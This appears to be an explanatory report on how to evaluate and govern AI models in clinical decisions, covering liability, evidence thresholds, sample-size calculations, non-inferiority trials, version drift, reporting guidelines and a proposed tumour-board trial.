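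Utah requires companies in its pilots to carry malpractice insurance or cover the risk from their own funds, and patients keep their right to sue. These measures alone can't replace this, because they may compensate a patient after an injury but can't stop a bad prescription renewal. The State of Utah's presentation to the medical board lists new terms and conditions that clarify liability among the improvements to the Doctronic pilot, which suggests that responsibility for injuries was not clear enough at first.

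The argument for having a person who can refuse is an argument for giving someone real authority to do so, which requires more than a signature. In the second phase of the Doctronic pilot, the physician whose name is on a prescription renewal may never see it. The pharmacist will see it and can send it back to a physician, so the pharmacist is best placed to refuse. Pharmacists would need information about the patient, as well as the name of the drug, to use that power well.

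Liability should also fall on those who decide how a review works. From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply new product liability rules that treat software as a product, so an injured patient will be able to claim against the maker of a defective system without proving negligence. Hospitals control other conditions of the review. If Mrs Keller's hospital gives its board three minutes and a summary that leaves out her heart attack, the hospital should be liable for the result, because the specialists who signed the recommendation had almost no chance of catching the error.

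## What evidence would justify trusting a model with these decisions?

How much evidence a hospital needs depends on what the model will do and who would catch its mistakes. Good results on old cases and a short supervised trial may be enough for a second opinion that a specialist reads after making up her mind. A hospital would need a randomised trial with thousands of patients before letting a model set Mr Duarte's place in the queue with nobody checking, and none of the triage studies described so far comes close to that.

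### Evidence for each role

Konzmann and colleagues propose matching the evidence required to the clinical risk. They think hospitals can already use models for administrative work they consider low-risk, including case summaries. For routine cancers with clear guidelines, they would let a model advise before the meeting if clinicians review its output. For rare or complex cases, they advise against using a model even in this way without substantial oversight.

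Summaries probably belong in a higher tier, because a board can miss a lot when its summary leaves out a patient's heart attack. It makes more sense to start from the model's role.

Before using a model for second opinions, a hospital should measure how often its own clinicians accept good advice and resist bad advice, as the dermatology study did. Asking clinicians whether they like the tool does not replace this measurement. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians at an Israeli hospital rated answers to 50 of their own clinical dilemmas. Their satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the papers the answers cited. Five physicians are too few to rule out a weak correlation, but the result gives hospitals no reason to treat satisfaction as a sign of quality.

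Software that alerts doctors to errors should be tested on data where errors are as common as they are in practice. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drug orders a week lack a necessary heart ultrasound. Software that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce about 59 alerts, of which only nine are right. In a test set with 500 faulty and 500 correct orders, 450 of the same software's 475 alerts would be right, so its alerts would seem much more reliable than they are in practice. The hospital should also check a random sample of the orders that raised no alert, to find errors the software missed.

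When a model drafts a document for a clinician to sign, studies should assess the signed version. Researchers could delete one important fact from each of a set of drafts and count how many signed versions still lack it. They would also need a comparison group of clinicians who write from the record without a draft, because clinicians also forget facts when they write unaided.

If nobody reviews a model's decisions, every error it makes reaches a patient. Using a model this way therefore requires evidence about patient outcomes, a firm upper limit on serious errors, and proof that the model refers cases it can't handle to a clinician.

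### From old cases to routine use

A retrospective test, which uses old cases, shows whether a model can give good answers, but even a very large one doesn't establish that the model is safe. Wang and colleagues had 250 physicians from 98 institutions write plans for difficult lung cancer cases. Plans written without help averaged 53 out of 100 for meeting an expert panel's requirements. The average was 61 when physicians used a reference tool that searched the AI system's knowledge base, and 66 when they used the system itself. The researchers also scored whether plans were "complete and safe", but they explain that "safe" means only that the text met their scoring rules.

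In a silent trial, the model works on live cases with whatever the record contains that day. This can expose problems that don't appear in tidy old cases, such as scan reports that arrive after the meeting, and it shows how many alerts a normal week would bring. It also raises an ethical problem because serious warnings can go unseen, as happened with Penda's red alerts about a patient who died. A silent trial should therefore have a clinician outside the treating team who reads the most serious warnings promptly and can step in.

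Researchers must show clinicians the output to learn how they use it. Penda learned from early live use that clinicians often didn't click the button for advice, which a silent trial could not have revealed. A few dozen closely watched cases may be enough to find faults like this. But if care improves during such a test, the cause might be the coaching, the extra attention or a run of easier cases.

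A randomised trial can separate the tool's effect from those other causes if both groups get the same coaching and attention. But trials usually end before clinicians have settled into new habits, and they are rarely large enough to detect uncommon harms. Monitoring after release has to cover those later habits and uncommon harms, as well as new kinds of patients and new versions of the model.

### How many cases are enough?

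A small test that finds no serious errors is weak evidence that a model rarely makes them. If a model makes a serious error in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n.

| Cases without a serious error | Error rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 17 | up to 16% |
| 100 | up to 3% |
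| 300 | up to 1% |
| 3,000 | up to 0.1% |

The tumour board in Mainz used its models for 17 patients. Even if the models had made no serious errors among these patients, their true serious error rate could still have been about one in six.

Only cases where the error could occur count towards n. To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of the most urgent patients at triage, researchers need about 300 such patients without a miss. If these patients make up 1% of arrivals, the study has to cover about 30,000 people. The study in Lille had four patients at the most urgent level. The rule also assumes that somebody would recognise a serious error, which is doubtful when reviewers see only the model's own summary.

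Showing that a model improves outcomes takes even more patients. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate formula is:

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the model. Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 patients per group. A trial that randomises clinicians needs 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. In this formula, m is the number of patients per clinician and r, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how similar their results are. With 91 patients per clinician and an assumed r of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 20,500 patients, or 225 clinicians. The Kenyan trial had 52 clinicians in one group and 51 in the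 other.

Agweyu and colleagues had assumed a multiplier of 1.5, which would lower the figure to about 16,200. In their simulations, detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. A single hospital could never run a study of that size, so evidence on rare harms will have to come from pooled monitoring across many hospitals.

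### When "no worse" is good enough

A model that makes decisions faster or more cheaply than clinicians may be worth using even if its decisions are no better. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the model's decisions are worse by more than an agreed margin. Suppose clinicians make serious errors in 5% of cases and the margin is 2 percentage points. The model passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below 2 extra errors per 100 cases. If the model is just as good as the clinicians, the trial needs about 1,900 patients per group for the model to have an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of 1 point, it needs about 7,500 per group.

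Companies therefore have a financial reason to prefer a wide margin. But the margin is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable in return for speed or lower costs, so patients who have had the disease and clinicians who have no stake in the product should set it together, not the company or the managers who would save money. An ethics committee should be able to reject the margin.

They should also set the margin before the trial starts. Agweyu and colleagues set no margin. Their worst-case estimate was one extra treatment failure per 1,000 patients, which would have satisfied a margin of five per 1,000. But anyone who chooses a margin after seeing the results can choose one that the model passes.

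A model can pass a non-inferiority trial more easily if the trial is run carelessly. If clinicians ignore the model's advice, or follow-up misses half the complications, the two groups will look alike whether or not the model is safe. These trials should therefore report how often clinicians acted on the advice and include cases in which a bad recommendation would show up in the results.

### The model changes before the results appear

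The Kenyan trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and finished recruiting that July. By the time the article appeared in June 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.4. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better and call their own results a "temporal benchmark". *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* warns that the same chatbot may also run on different models over time.

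A hospital can keep using the exact version of a model that it tested. This is easiest with an open model on the hospital's own computers, as in Mainz, because no company can withdraw it. But an unchanged model won't have information about a drug approved next year, and the hospital may keep using it when a safer one is available.

Re-testing each new version on a fixed set of cases takes little time or money, but the set gradually becomes less useful because guidelines change and published cases may end up in the training data. Re-testing on a small set can also miss a serious decline. If the old version made serious errors in 6 of 300 cases and the new one in 12 others, chance could easily explain the increase.

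Continuous monitoring uses current patients, so it can reveal problems that don't appear in an old test set. But it detects them only after patients have been exposed, and it can be slow. If reviewers check 50 cases a week and an update doubles the rate of serious errors from 1% to 2%, they would expect to find 10 errors in ten weeks instead of 5. An alarm set to go off at 10 errors would have only about a 54% chance of going off by then.

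A regulator can also approve planned changes in advance, on condition that the new version passes agreed tests. This works well for an adjusted alert threshold or an updated guideline. It is less suitable when a supplier replaces the whole underlying model, because the new one may fail in ways that nobody thought to test. Small losses can also add up. If each of five updates may be 1 percentage point worse than the previous version, the fifth could be 5 points worse than the one in the trial. Every update should therefore be compared with the original trial version, or at least with its recorded answers.

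None of these options is enough by itself, but a reasonable combination would be to freeze the version during a trial, re-test each update, and run the update silently on live cases for a few weeks before clinicians see its output. A model that decides without review needs more than these checks, and if it is replaced with a substantially different version, clinicians should go back to reviewing its decisions.

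### The cost of waiting

Delay can harm patients too, especially where there is no specialist to ask. Agweyu and colleagues write that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. They also cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Better decisions in clinics could prevent some of these deaths.

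The trial's figures support moving quickly. Its average estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that is correct, a network that sees 200,000 patients a year would have 1,000 avoidable failures each year it waited. At the pessimistic end of the range, using the tool early would cause 200 extra failures.

This is a good argument for starting in clinics like Penda's, but it does little to justify skipping a trial. Most health systems have to introduce a tool in stages, so they can randomly choose which clinics get it first and compare them with those still waiting. The trial need not take long. The one in Kenya enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, and publication took another 11 months.

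In a clinic with no specialist, a model should be compared with the care patients get now, and it may be worth using even if it is worse than a specialist. But the clinic also has nobody to notice when the model is badly wrong, so evidence from a hospital where senior doctors caught its errors can't establish that it is safe there. Mrs Keller's hospital already has a full tumour board, so it would probably lose very little by waiting another year for good evidence.

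### What researchers should report

A hospital can use published evidence only if the article explains what the researchers did. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items. Researchers following it should report the model's version, the settings that control randomness, the date on which they queried a closed model, the intended level of human oversight, and results for any updated version.

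*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) sets out CHART, a standard for studies in which a chatbot summarises evidence or gives health advice. Under CHART, researchers should state how they chose the sample size, whether they put each question into a separate chat, and whether any answers were potentially harmful. The detail about separate chats matters for the liver tumour study from Aachen, where all the cases went into one chat. CHART doesn't cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time.

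DECIDE-AI is for early live evaluation. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it concentrates on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. The version printed in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well* has 17 items specific to AI, including who will use the system and where it fits into a patient's care. CONSORT-AI applies to reports of randomised trials. Its requirements, as listed in *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, include the interaction between people and the system, the skills users need, and an analysis of errors.

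Reporting and blinding are often poor, at least in studies of models working alone. In Huo and colleagues' review of 137 studies from the first year after ChatGPT's release, fewer than 40% gave key details such as the date of the queries or the number of chats, and most didn't identify the model adequately. Of the 31 tumour board studies that Konzmann and colleagues reviewed, only three fully reported the model's settings and eight hid the source of the recommendations from the assessors. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* found no blinding in 24 of 31 studies, and *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* found that studies often omitted how researchers prompted the model.

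Many of those studies were published before the standards existed, so reporting may be improving. A complete report can still describe a weak study, and Huo and colleagues stress that CHART is not a tool for judging quality. But full reporting lets readers find the weaknesses. For example, Agweyu and colleagues, who followed CONSORT-AI, disclose that a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool, which affected 45 visits.

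### A trial for a tumour board

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to know whether a model could prevent omissions like the missing heart ultrasound in Mrs Keller's case. A week before each breast cancer meeting, the model reads each patient's full record and sends the doctor preparing the case up to five suspected gaps or contradictions, each with the relevant passage. It does not recommend treatment. Doctors in the comparison group get a standard printed checklist, so that the trial measures the model's effect beyond that of a reminder to look again.

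The trial should randomise whole boards rather than patients, because doctors would apply what they learned from one patient's prompts to the next patient. The software should stay the same throughout. If the supplier withdraws it, all the boards should switch on the same day, and the researchers should analyse the later patients separately.

The primary outcome is the share of patients whose first board meeting has a serious fault. A fault is serious if the board has to postpone its decision because information is missing, or if it recommends something that a fact in the record should have ruled out. Good boards often disagree about treatment, so any plan that the assessors consider reasonable counts as sound.

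Two breast cancer specialists from outside the trial judge each case independently, and a third settles disagreements. They work from the original record as it stood on the day of the meeting, not from a summary. An assistant removes the model's prompts and retypes every recommendation in the same format. To check the blinding, the assessors then guess which group each case came from, as the graders in Boston did with their lists of diagnoses.

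If 15% of patients have a serious fault without the model, detecting a fall to 10% takes about 680 patients per group before allowing for clustering. With 60 patients per board and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.02, the requirement rises to about 1,490 patients, or 25 boards, per group. Recruiting 28 boards per group would leave room for hospitals that drop out. All these rates are assumptions, and a silent trial should measure the actual rates beforehand.

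The researchers count harms in both groups, including unnecessary biopsies, delays in starting treatment, and gaps that nobody followed up because the model had not flagged them. If the model causes no serious harm to any of the roughly 1,500 patients in its group, the upper limit on the rate of such harm is about 0.2%. The researchers also follow recurrence and survival through the cancer registry, although a trial of this size would probably detect only a large difference in either.

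An independent committee reviews safety after the first 300 patients, then compares the groups after 1,000 and 2,000 patients and at the end. Three comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce a false difference about 11% of the time, so the early ones need stricter thresholds. The committee pauses the trial for any death or permanent injury that it traces to a prompt. It stops the trial for harm if serious faults are more common with the model and the P value is below 0.01. It stops early for benefit only if the P value is below 0.001, because early results often exaggerate a benefit and a shorter trial is less likely to detect rare harms.
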